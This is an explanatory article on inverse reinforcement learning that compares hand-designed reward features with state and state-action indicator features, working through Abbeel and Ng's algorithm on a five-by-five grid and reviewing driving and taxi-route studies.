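# Choosing reward features when learning from demonstrations: task-specific features versus state and state-action indicators

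## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function (a rule that gives every situation a score) from demonstrations. A machine records an expert carrying out a task, and a learning method then searches for a reward function that explains the recorded behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. They wanted to use it to pass skills on to machines and to find out what natural systems, such as animals, are optimizing.

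The practical reason to learn a reward from demonstrations is that people can often do a task well without being able to write down what doing it well means. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the curb, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Although Abbeel and Ng could drive, they did not believe they could confidently state those weights.

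A learner can represent what the expert wants only in terms of features, the quantities its designer supplies. The designer can supply a few features that seem to matter for the task, which keeps the learning problem small but leaves out anything the designer didn't think of. Alternatively, the designer can give each state its own feature, which leaves nothing out but requires much more data.

### A walker, a target and a wet patch

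The problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of landing in each state after taking an action in the current one), a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function $R$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted total reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies $R$ and the computer looks for the policy with the highest value. In inverse reinforcement learning, $R$ is not given, and the learner instead has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions.

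A five-by-five grid is enough to show how this works. Its 25 cells are the states. The four actions are moves up, down, left and right, and a walker who moves into a wall stays in place. The start (S) is in row 3, column 1. The target (T) is in row 3, column 5, and is absorbing, meaning that a walker who arrives stays there. A wet patch (W) covers rows 2 to 4 of column 3.

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
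|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | | • | • | • | |
| **Row 2** | | • | W | • | |
| **Row 3** | S | • | W | • | T |
| **Row 4** | | | W | | |
| **Row 5** | | | | | |

The direct route takes 4 moves and goes through the wet patch. The expert follows the dots and takes 8 moves: one right, two up, two right, two down, one right. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and that the expert's true reward in each cell is minus the distance to the target, counted in moves as if the patch were dry. Wet cells have a further 20 subtracted. The learner is given the layout and the expert's eight moves, but not the penalty for wet cells.

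### Why not copy the moves

A simple alternative to learning a reward is behavior cloning, which uses the demonstrations as labeled examples to train a policy that predicts the expert's action from the state. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, recommends it where the policy will encounter states similar to those in the data.

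One mistake by a cloned policy can lead to a state that the expert never visited, where the policy has no example to follow and its errors compound. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, call this covariate shift and count it among the main obstacles to relying on cloned policies. They also describe a remedy that works well in practice but takes more of the expert's time: let the learner act, have the expert label the states it reaches, and retrain.

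In the grid, the demonstration supplies an example for eight cells and none for 16 others, not counting the target, so a clone in row 5 has no example to copy. A reward function covers those cells too, because a planner can use it to compute the best route from any of them. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A clone learns to turn right at a particular intersection, while a learner that has inferred the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan through intersections the expert never saw. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes an application of this idea to Google Maps, which fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

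Abbeel and Ng compared the two approaches on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 square regions, a few of which had a reward. Their reward-learning method came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrated trajectories. A rule that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen one, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more trajectories. The comparison somewhat favors reward learning, because the learner had one indicator feature per region and the experimenters built the true reward from the same indicators.

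There is also a theoretical argument for restricting the possible rewards. If success means earning as much reward as the demonstrator, rather than reproducing the demonstrator's actions, it can be enough to know that the true reward belongs to a small class. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) proves that learning is then possible even in cases where cloning fails. A short list of features is a similar restriction because it narrows down the rewards the demonstrator could have.

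However, the advantage outside the demonstrated states is not guaranteed, because many rewards fit the same demonstrations equally well. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) stresses that these rewards can lead to different behavior in a new environment.

### From features to the value of a policy

A feature is a number computed from a state, or from a state and an action, on which the reward may depend. Write $\phi(s)$ for the list of all $k$ features of state $s$. A linear reward is a weighted sum of them,

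$$R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s) = w_1\phi_1(s)+\dots+w_k\phi_k(s),$$

and the weights $w$ are what the method learns. In the grid, with distance and wetness as the two features, the expert's weights are $-1$ and $-20$.

Linearity lets the value of a policy split into a part that depends on what the expert wants and a part that depends only on where the policy goes. Substitute the linear reward into the definition of value. The weights are the same at every step, so they move outside the sum and outside the expectation:

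$$V(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\Big]=E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t)\Big]=w\cdot E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big]=w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the walker follows $\pi$. Anyone who can simulate the policy can compute $\mu(\pi)$ without knowing the reward. On the direct route the distances are 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0 from then on, so the distance total is $4+3(0.9)+2(0.9)^2+(0.9)^3\approx 9.05$. The walker is in the wet only at the third cell, so the wet total is $0.9^2=0.81$. On the expert's route the two totals are 19.52 and 0. Under the expert's weights, the direct route has a value of about $-25.2$ and the route round the patch about $-19.5$, so the expert goes round.

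A finer record of where a policy goes is its occupancy measure, which Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, define as the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair:

$$x^\pi(s,a)=E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)\Big].$$

A policy's value is each state-action pair's reward times its occupancy, summed over all pairs. Each feature expectation is the same sum with the feature in place of the reward, so the feature expectations $\mu$ summarize the occupancies $x$. How much information about $x$ is lost depends on the features.

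A designer could describe the grid to a learner in three ways:

- **Task-specific features.** The designer supplies the distance to the target and stops there, which leaves 1 weight to learn, or adds a "wet" feature equal to 1 in the three wet cells and 0 elsewhere, which makes 2.
- **State indicators.** Each cell has a feature equal to 1 in that cell and 0 everywhere else. There are 25 weights, and the learner has no notion of distance or of wetness.
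- **State-action indicators.** Each combination of a cell and a move has its own feature, for 100 weights. Now the reward can even differ between moving left and moving right from the same cell.

Syed and colleagues point out that with state-action indicators, the feature expectations are the occupancy measure itself, so the summary loses no information. Using distance and wetness as features instead reduces the occupancy measure from 100 numbers to two feature expectations.

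### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's starting point is that a learner who wants to do as well as the expert does not need the expert's weights. Suppose that the feature expectations of some policy $\pi$ lie within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. Then for the unknown true weights $w^*$,

$$|V(\pi)-V(\pi_E)|=|w^*\cdot(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E)|\le\|w^*\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2\le\varepsilon.$$

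The first step is the value identity, and the second is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step uses the convention that the weight vector has length at most 1. This loses no generality, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant changes no decision. The argument holds for every such weight vector at once, so it holds for $w^*$ even when $w^*$ is unknown. It requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of the learner's features, but the expert need not be optimal.

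The task is now to find a policy with the right feature expectations, and the algorithm does this by guessing rewards and discarding them.

1. Estimate $\mu_E$ by averaging the discounted feature totals over the demonstrations. (The number of demonstrations this takes grows with the number of features.) Pick any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu_0$.
2. Find the weights on which the expert most outperforms every policy found so far. Formally, choose $w$ with $\|w\|_2\le 1$ to make the smallest of the margins $w\cdot(\mu_E-\mu_j)$ as large as possible, and call that smallest margin $t$.
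3. If $t\le\varepsilon$, stop: no weights remain on which the expert beats all the policies in the list by more than $\varepsilon$.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$, compute its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

The grid is small enough to do this by hand. Abbeel and Ng assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1, so we divide the distance by 6, its largest value on the grid. The expert's feature expectations for distance and wetness become (3.25, 0). We take the direct route as the first policy.

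| Round | Weights (distance, wet) | Best policy for those weights | Its feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | direct route, through the wet | (1.51, 0.81) |
| 1 | (0.91, −0.42) | walk to a far corner and stay there | (9.52, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.10, −0.99) | go round the patch | (3.25, 0) |

The round 1 weights wrongly reward the walker for being far from the target. They are a reasonable guess at that stage because the only policy available for comparison was the direct route, and the expert spent more time far away and less time in the wet than that policy did. The resulting policy stays in a corner and has a far larger distance total than the expert, which corrects the sign of the distance weight in round 2. The next policy goes round the patch and its feature expectations equal the expert's, so the margin drops to zero and the algorithm stops.

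In the original units, the round 2 reward makes a wet cell as bad as about 59 cells of distance, while the expert's own figure was 20. Any figure above about 13 makes the same route optimal, so we can't tell from the demonstration which one the expert used. This is an example of reward ambiguity, which means that many different rewards explain the same behavior. The ambiguity doesn't hurt the walker's performance on this grid, because its feature expectations match the expert's and so its value matches too, whatever the true figure is.

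In larger problems, the list may not contain a policy that matches the expert. Abbeel and Ng then either have a person inspect the candidates and choose one, or compute the mixture of policies whose feature expectations come closest to $\mu_E$. To follow a mixture, the learner draws one policy at random at the start and keeps to it. Syed and colleagues later showed how to turn such a mixture into a single ordinary policy of equal value by averaging the policies' occupancy measures. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most on the order of $\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$, so it grows only a little faster than the number of features.

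They also tried the method on a simulated highway, with 15 features that recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that sought them. Judged by eye, the learned policies reproduced every style. For the nasty driver, the feature expectation for collisions was 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned policy. The learned weight on collisions was positive for the nasty driver and negative for the nice one. There was no true reward to score the policies against, and a person had picked each policy from the algorithm's candidates. All five styles also concerned lanes and collisions, which the features covered. A driver who cared about something else, such as a smooth ride, would have been a harder test.

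### Experts who are only roughly right

Real experts make mistakes, so there may be no informative reward for which the demonstrated behavior is exactly optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always works, but it is useless because it makes all behavior optimal. Mixing policies can still match the expert's feature expectations, but many different mixtures do so, and Abbeel and Ng's method has no principled way to choose among them.

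*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing, among all the probability distributions over paths that reproduce the expert's feature totals, the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that adds no assumptions beyond those totals. When each action has only one possible outcome, the probability of a path under this distribution is proportional to $e^{\text{reward of the path}}$, so paths with equal reward are equally likely. Without discounting, the expert's route on the grid has a total reward of $-26$ and the direct route $-30$, so the model makes the expert's route $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable as the direct one. Under this model, an expert with this reward could still walk through the wet by mistake, though that is unlikely.

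An expert of this sort is soft-optimal: better actions come up more often, but not always. Where outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 formula makes the modeled expert too fond of gambles, and a later version, maximum causal entropy, removes the fault by counting only the randomness in the expert's choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the policy that results. For a process with no fixed end it is

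$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad Q(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,E\big[V(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. These are the standard equations for optimal planning with one change: a "soft" maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the hard maximum over actions. Economists who study how people make sequences of choices had reached the same formula by another road, and Rawat and Rust trace the equivalence in detail.

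To learn the weights, the method starts from any $w$, computes the soft-optimal policy, and moves $w$ in the direction $\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$. If the expert collects more of some feature than the current policy does, the weight on that feature goes up. The updates stop when the policy's feature expectations match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still applies. For a linear reward, this procedure is also maximum likelihood estimation, which finds the weights that make the recorded demonstrations most probable.

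Ziebart and colleagues tested the idea on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. Each of the more than 300,000 road segments was a state, and each destination was an absorbing state, as in the grid. They assumed that a driver's preferences do not depend on the destination, so they could learn a single set of weights from trips to different destinations. On trips held back for testing, the most likely route under the model matched 78.8 percent of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72.4 percent for a rule that predicted the fastest route. The model used 22 features for such things as road type, speed, number of lanes and sharpness of turns, whereas one indicator per road segment would have required more than 300,000 features.

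## Features designed for the task

Ziebart and colleagues chose the task-specific road features in the taxi experiment because drivers plausibly care about them. A designer who chooses features this way makes assumptions about the expert before the learner sees any demonstrations.

A designer who supplies distance to the target as a feature on the five-by-five grid makes three claims. The first is that distance may matter to the walker, which is a weak claim because the learner can still set the weight to zero. The second is that cells at the same distance deserve the same reward as far as distance goes. Five cells lie four moves from the target, so whatever the learner works out about one of them also applies to the other four. The third comes from using a single weight, which means that each extra cell of distance changes the reward by the same amount, whether the walker is one cell away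 or five. These claims leave the learner with less to find out, but any of them can be wrong.

### One number or several bins

A designer who is unsure about the shape can cut the distance into bins. The grid has seven possible distances, from 0 to 6, and each can have its own feature, equal to 1 when the walker is at that distance and 0 otherwise. The two versions of the reward are

$$R(s)=w\,d(s)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(s)=\sum_{j=0}^{6}w_j\,\mathbf 1\big(d(s)=j\big),$$

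where $d(s)$ is the distance from cell $s$ to the target. The binned reward can take any shape. Setting $w_j=-j$ gives back a straight line. A walker who doesn't mind being up to three cells away, but dislikes anything farther, needs $w_0$ to $w_3$ equal to 0 and the rest equal to $-1$, which no single weight on distance can reproduce. The bins still need only 7 weights where state indicators would need 25, because cells at the same distance share a weight.

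The binned version's extra freedom requires more data. The expert's route passes through cells at every distance from 0 to 5 but never reaches distance 6, which occurs only in the two left-hand corners. In the straight-line version, the weight learned from the other cells also sets the reward in those corners. In the binned version, distance 6 has its own weight, which the other six don't affect, so the only evidence about it is that the expert stayed away. Wider bins are a compromise between the two versions. If distances 4 to 6 share a bin, the corners get the same reward as cells the expert visited.

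A designer can also keep a single weight and apply a nonlinear function to the distance before learning, but the designer has to know the right function, because the learner can change only the weight. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) uses $e^{d}$ as Pac-Man's safety feature, where $d$ is the distance to the ghost, and $1/d$ as the ghost's version. The ghost's function is plausible for a hunter, since closing in from two cells to one adds 0.5, while closing in from ten to nine adds only about 0.01. Pac-Man's function is odd as written, because retreating from one cell away to two adds about 4.7 and retreating from nine to ten adds about 13,900, so changes in distance would matter most to Pac-Man when the ghost is farthest away.

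### Five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng used bins in their highway simulator. The car travels at 25 meters per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Five of the 15 features record which of these positions the car is in. The other ten record the distance to the closest car in the same lane, rounded to the nearest car length, from −7 to +2, where 0 is a collision. A single weight on this signed distance would not work, because the reward could then only rise or fall steadily from −7 to +2, and drivers who want to hit or avoid other cars need a reward that singles out 0.

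Besides the nice and nasty drivers, there were three others. The "right lane nice" driver kept to the right lane and drove off the road to avoid cars in it. The "right lane nasty" driver stayed off the road on the right and came back to hit cars. The "middle lane" driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored the other cars. The table gives the frequency of collisions and some of the learned weights.

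| Style | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learned policy | Weight: collision | Weight: middle lane | Weight: right lane | Weight: off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.058 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nice | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 | −0.039 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 | −0.067 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
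| Middle lane | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 | −0.015 |

The last two drivers are the most informative pair because they collided equally often, but one was aiming at other cars and the other failed to avoid them. The learned weights reflect this difference. For the right-lane nasty driver, the collision weight is the largest of those shown, while for the middle-lane driver it is tiny compared with the lane weight. A learner that only counted collisions could not have distinguished the two. Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory provides guarantees only about performance, not about the weights, so the table is encouraging but not conclusive.

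The 15 features also assume that lane and distance contribute separately to the reward. A linear reward adds the lane's weight to the distance bin's weight, so 15 weights have to cover 50 combinations of lane and distance. These features cannot represent a driver who minds a close car in the left lane but not in the right one.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) also describes driving styles with a weighted sum of designed features, though it learns from comparisons between drives rather than from demonstrations. For a fast driver, the researchers learned the weight on progress. For aggressive and timid drivers, they learned the weights on overtaking and collisions, and they held all the other weights fixed.

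### Roads as lists of properties

The taxi features are also bins. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper about the same 25 drivers, lists many of these features. Roads are grouped by type (highway, major street or local street), by speed (four bands) and by number of lanes (one, two, or three or more). Turns are grouped by angle, from hard left to hard right. The feature totals for a route are the miles driven in each road category and the number of turns of each kind. One example in the paper has 3.3 miles of highway, 0.3 miles of local streets and 25 intersections crossed without turning.

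Describing roads like this assumes that a mile of two-lane highway gives a driver the same reward anywhere in Pittsburgh. With this assumption, the weights apply even to roads that no driver in the data used, and can be learned from a modest number of trips. Ziebart and colleagues started with about 13,000 recorded trips, discarded those that were too short, too noisy or too circular, trained on a fifth of the remainder (roughly 1,850 trips) and tested on the other 7,403. The model's predicted route shared at least 90 percent of its distance with the driver's on 53 percent of the test trips, compared with 43 percent for the fastest route.

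Drivers' preference for highways changes with the time of day, though. For the companion paper, the researchers asked the taxi drivers to rate influences on their routes from 1 to 5. Accidents scored 4.50, construction 4.42 and time of day 4.31. They then added features for accidents, congestion and closures, and made copies of the road features that were active only at certain times, so that highway driving in the rush hour could have its own weight. With this context, the accuracy of predicting a driver's next turn rose from 91.0 to 93.2 percent. They also gave each road segment its own feature to cover anything not captured by the named properties.

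*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) makes a much larger comparison across nine metropolitan areas, measuring how often the route chosen under each reward exactly matched the one a driver took. The fastest route matched 40.3 percent of the time. Engineers' hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7 percent, and learning weights on road properties raised it to 45.5 percent. Learning a separate adjustment for every road segment gave 49.3 percent. The designed properties therefore captured a useful part of what drivers wanted, but not all of it.

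### Telling the learner which direction is good

In the first round on the grid, the learner inferred a reward for the walker that increased with distance from the target. A designer who knows that the reward should decrease with distance can rule this out in advance by fixing the sign of the distance weight.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, built a method on this kind of knowledge. The designer writes every feature so that more of it is better, and the weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1. The learner then looks for the policy, or mixture of policies, that solves

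$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w\ge 0,\;\sum_i w_i=1}\;w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big).$$

The inner minimum is the worst case for the learner. It puts all the weight on the feature where the learner's lead over the expert is smallest, so the learner maximizes its smallest lead. Copying the expert gives a lead of zero on every feature, so the best achievable value is never negative. A policy that beats the expert on every feature earns more reward than the expert under every reward function the designer has allowed.

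Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with three features. The collision feature is 0 when the car touches another car and ½ otherwise. The off-road feature is 0 when the car is on the grass and ½ otherwise. The speed feature is ½, ¾ or 1 for the three available speeds. The "fast" expert drove at top speed and did not care about collisions, while the "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

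| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method, fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's method, bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's method, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

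Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced the bad driver faithfully, and Syed and Schapire's did far better. But the last two rows are identical, so with the bad expert, the learner drove as it would have without any demonstration. The improvement came from the designer's knowledge of the signs of the reward weights. The fast expert's demonstration did affect the learner, which kept the high speed and halved the collisions instead of slowing down.

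Whether this counts as doing better depends on what the expert wanted. Abbeel and Ng's nasty driver hit cars on purpose, but no reward with nonnegative weights on Syed and Schapire's features can favor collisions, so the learner would correct them as if they were mistakes. A designer probably wants that for collisions, but the right sign for a feature's weight is not always obvious. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* surveyed 21 students who drove regularly. None liked being stuck behind a slow driver, but nine were against exploring an unfamiliar area, eight were in favor and four were indifferent.

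When it is unclear whether a feature raises or lowers reward, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. This requires few extra demonstrations, because the number needed for their guarantee grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But if every feature is paired with its negative, the learner loses the chance of beating the expert. Any departure from the expert's feature expectations makes the learner do worse on one feature in a pair, so its smallest lead over the expert on any feature can't be above zero, and it goes back to imitation.

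Fixing the signs of rewards in advance remains common. The Google Maps researchers allowed only zero or negative rewards, so that no stretch of road could be worth driving for its own sake. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models route choice over 714 road segments in Shanghai with fuel use, travel time and discomfort as its three features, each entered as a negative number. The paper defines discomfort as higher on faster roads, so its model can't represent a driver who finds fast roads relaxing.

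*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much designed features contribute before any weights are learned. The researchers recorded ten pairs of people driving small vehicles next to each other, and fitted nonnegative weights to 900 moments from the recordings. Choosing at random among the candidate movements gave the drivers' actual choices a log-likelihood of −4.77. Giving every designed feature the same weight raised it to −3.79, and fitting the weights raised it to −3.35. The choice of features and their signs therefore accounted for about 70 percent of the improvement over chance. That share depends on the units used for the features, because the same weight has a different effect on a distance in meters than on one in centimeters.

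### Units and scale

*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2007) shows with a small example that units can also undermine the guarantee behind Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. In the example, two features each have a true weight of $\sqrt2/2$, about 0.71. The expert's feature expectations are $(0,\,1)$ and the learner's are $(-0.01,\,1)$, so the gap is $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the learner's return is 99 percent of the expert's.

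Now suppose that the expert's reward uses the same features in different units, so that the first is really $\lambda_1$ times as large as the learner's version and the second $\lambda_2$ times as large. The learner's policy has not changed, and in the learner's units it is still within 0.01 of the expert. Its value relative to the expert's is

$$\frac{V(\pi)}{V(\pi_E)}=\frac{\lambda_2\,\mu_{E,2}-\lambda_1\varepsilon}{\lambda_2\,\mu_{E,2}}=1-\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{E,2}},$$

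where $\mu_{E,2}$ is the expert's expectation for the second feature, here 1. With $\lambda_1=1000$ and $\lambda_2=1$ the ratio is $1-10=-9$. The expert earns about 0.7 and the learner about −6.4. As $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ grows, the ratio falls without limit.

This does not contradict Abbeel and Ng's proof, which assumes that the true weight vector has length at most 1. Dividing the expert's reward by a constant to meet that condition gives weights of about 1 and 0.001 in the learner's units. The learner then falls short by 0.01, exactly as guaranteed, but the expert's total value is only 0.001. A guarantee of coming within $\varepsilon$ of the expert is of little use if the expert's total value is smaller than $\varepsilon$. Units would not matter if the feature expectations matched perfectly, but a learner with a limited number of demonstrations can't rely on a perfect match.

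The grid example is also sensitive to feature scaling. The earlier calculation divided the distance by 6, and the first guess made a wet cell count as much as 2.8 cells of distance. Without the division, the same demonstration and first policy make a wet cell count as much as 0.08 cells. The algorithm limits the length of the weight vector, so a feature with large values can produce a large margin with little weight, and it dominates the first guess. Later rounds can correct this.

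Neu and Szepesvári also ran an experiment on a 10 by 10 grid with five features. They mixed the features with a random matrix, which changes their scales but still allows them to represent the true reward. They measured error by how far the learned policy's action probabilities were from the expert's. The average error of Abbeel and Ng's method rose from 0.047 with the original features to 0.070 with the mixed ones. The average error of Neu and Szepesvári's preferred method, which measures each step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights, went from 0.005 to 0. The rise for Abbeel and Ng's method is not strong evidence on its own, because its results with the original features had a standard deviation of 0.148. Their method also aims to match the expert's value, whereas this error measures how well it matches the expert's actions.

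Designers usually handle differing units by scaling all features to a common range. Abbeel and Ng use 0 to 1, and Syed and Schapire use −1 to 1. This scaling is sensible, but it is still a judgment about the task. With distance divided by 6, equal weights on distance and wetness would make being six cells from the target as bad as standing in one wet cell.

### Why good features are hard to write

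Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, name three difficulties in designing features. The features have to represent what a given person cares about and be expressive enough to tell one person from another. Each feature also needs the right functional form, which often means a complicated formula tuned by hand.

Their own driving simulator had four hand-written features, for staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They designed each so that higher values are better and kept the weights nonnegative. The heading feature is the sine of the car's angle, with 90 degrees pointing straight down the road. By choosing a sine, the designer decides that being 10 degrees off lowers the feature by only 1.5 percent of its maximum, and that facing backward is worse than facing sideways. Formulas are also easy to get wrong.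 The printed lane feature lacks a minus sign, presumably because of a misprint, so it increases as the car drifts away from the center of its lane.

Katz and colleagues had 15 licensed drivers each compare 100 pairs of simulated trajectories, then fitted weights to each driver's choices. With the four features alone, the best trajectory was almost the same for 14 of the 15. They then used a small neural network to learn one additional feature for each driver. Predictions on 75 new comparisons improved for 14 drivers, by between 2 and 21 percent, and the best trajectories began to differ. For one driver, the learned feature peaked sharply at 90 degrees, quite unlike the sine. Predictions improved least for drivers whose choices the four features already predicted well.

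The researchers had chosen the distance between the two cars as one of the network's inputs. This distance is the same whether the other car is ahead or behind, so the learned feature had to treat both situations alike. When they added an input that showed whether the gap along the road was growing or shrinking, they found that the same driver preferred to be in front.

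## One feature for every state or state-action pair

Even the feature that Katz and colleagues learned depended on which inputs they chose for it. State indicators avoid choices of this kind by giving each state $i$ its own feature:

$$\phi_i(s)=\mathbf 1(s=i),\qquad R(s)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf 1(s=i)=w_s.$$

Only one feature is nonzero in any state, so the weighted sum is that state's weight, and this weight is the state's reward. Setting each weight to the expert's reward in that state reproduces the expert's reward exactly, so every reward on $|S|$ states is a linear reward with $|S|$ weights. Similarly, state-action indicators can represent every reward on state-action pairs with $|S||A|$ weights, where $R(s,a)=w_{s,a}$.

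The walker's true reward on the five-by-five grid needs these 25 weights:

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |
| **Row 2** | −5 | −4 | −23 | −2 | −1 |
| **Row 3** | −4 | −3 | −22 | −1 | 0 |
| **Row 4** | −5 | −4 | −23 | −2 | −1 |
| **Row 5** | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 |

With distance and wetness as features, the two weights −1 and −20 determine every entry in the table. A learner that uses indicators has to learn each entry separately, so evidence that the wet cell in row 2 is bad doesn't affect the weight of the wet cell in row 4.

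In their closing discussion, Abbeel and Ng say that assuming a linear reward is not very restrictive if the features are rich enough. In the extreme case of a separate feature for each state-action pair, they say, "fully general reward functions can be learned."

### What state indicators leave out

A reward that depends only on the state cannot penalize an action itself. Two moves from the same cell earn the same immediate reward, so if they also lead to the same place, no choice of state weights can make one better than the other. In the top left corner of the grid, for example, moving up and moving left both leave the walker in place. If someone has just painted the top wall, the walker may prefer to bump into the left one. The 100 state-action weights can express this preference with a −1 on moving up from that corner, but the 25 state weights cannot. The same problem comes up when two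 drugs have the same effect but different prices, if the state records only the patient's health.

A state reward can sometimes replace an action penalty. If every move reduces the walker's reward by 1, subtracting 1 from the reward of every cell except the target has the same effect.

State-action indicators can represent a reward that makes almost any behavior optimal. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some reward. One such reward assigns 1 to the policy's own action in each state and 0 to every other action. This reward fits the expert's behavior perfectly, but it only lists the action the expert takes in each state.

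### A linear program with one reward per state

Ng and Russell's first method, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, learns one reward for each state. It requires the expert's action in every state, not just the states that a few demonstrations cover. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, write the method out in full and implement it with standard software.

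Let $r$ be the list of unknown rewards, and let $P_*$ be the matrix of transition probabilities when the expert acts. The expert's values satisfy $v=r+\gamma P_*v$, which gives $v=(I-\gamma P_*)^{-1}r$. The expert's action is optimal in a state if it leads, on average, to at least as much value as any other action $a$ would. Writing $P_a$ for the transition probabilities when $a$ replaces the expert's action, the condition for all states at once is

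$$(P_*-P_a)(I-\gamma P_*)^{-1}r\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every other action }a.$$

Everything here except $r$ is known, so each row is a linear inequality in the rewards. The grid has 25 states with three alternative moves in each, which makes 75 inequalities.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of these conditions, so the method needs a way to choose among the solutions. It maximizes the sum, over all states, of the margin by which the expert's action beats the next-best one. Since doubling every reward would double the margins, it also requires each reward to lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda\sum_i|r_i|$ from the sum to favor small rewards that are zero in most states.

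A corridor of three cells shows what the penalty does. The moves are left and right, a walker who moves into a wall stays in place, and the expert always moves right. With $\gamma=0.9$, the margins add up to $3.8r_3-1.8r_2-2r_1$. If the rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the best choices are:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
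| 2 to 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

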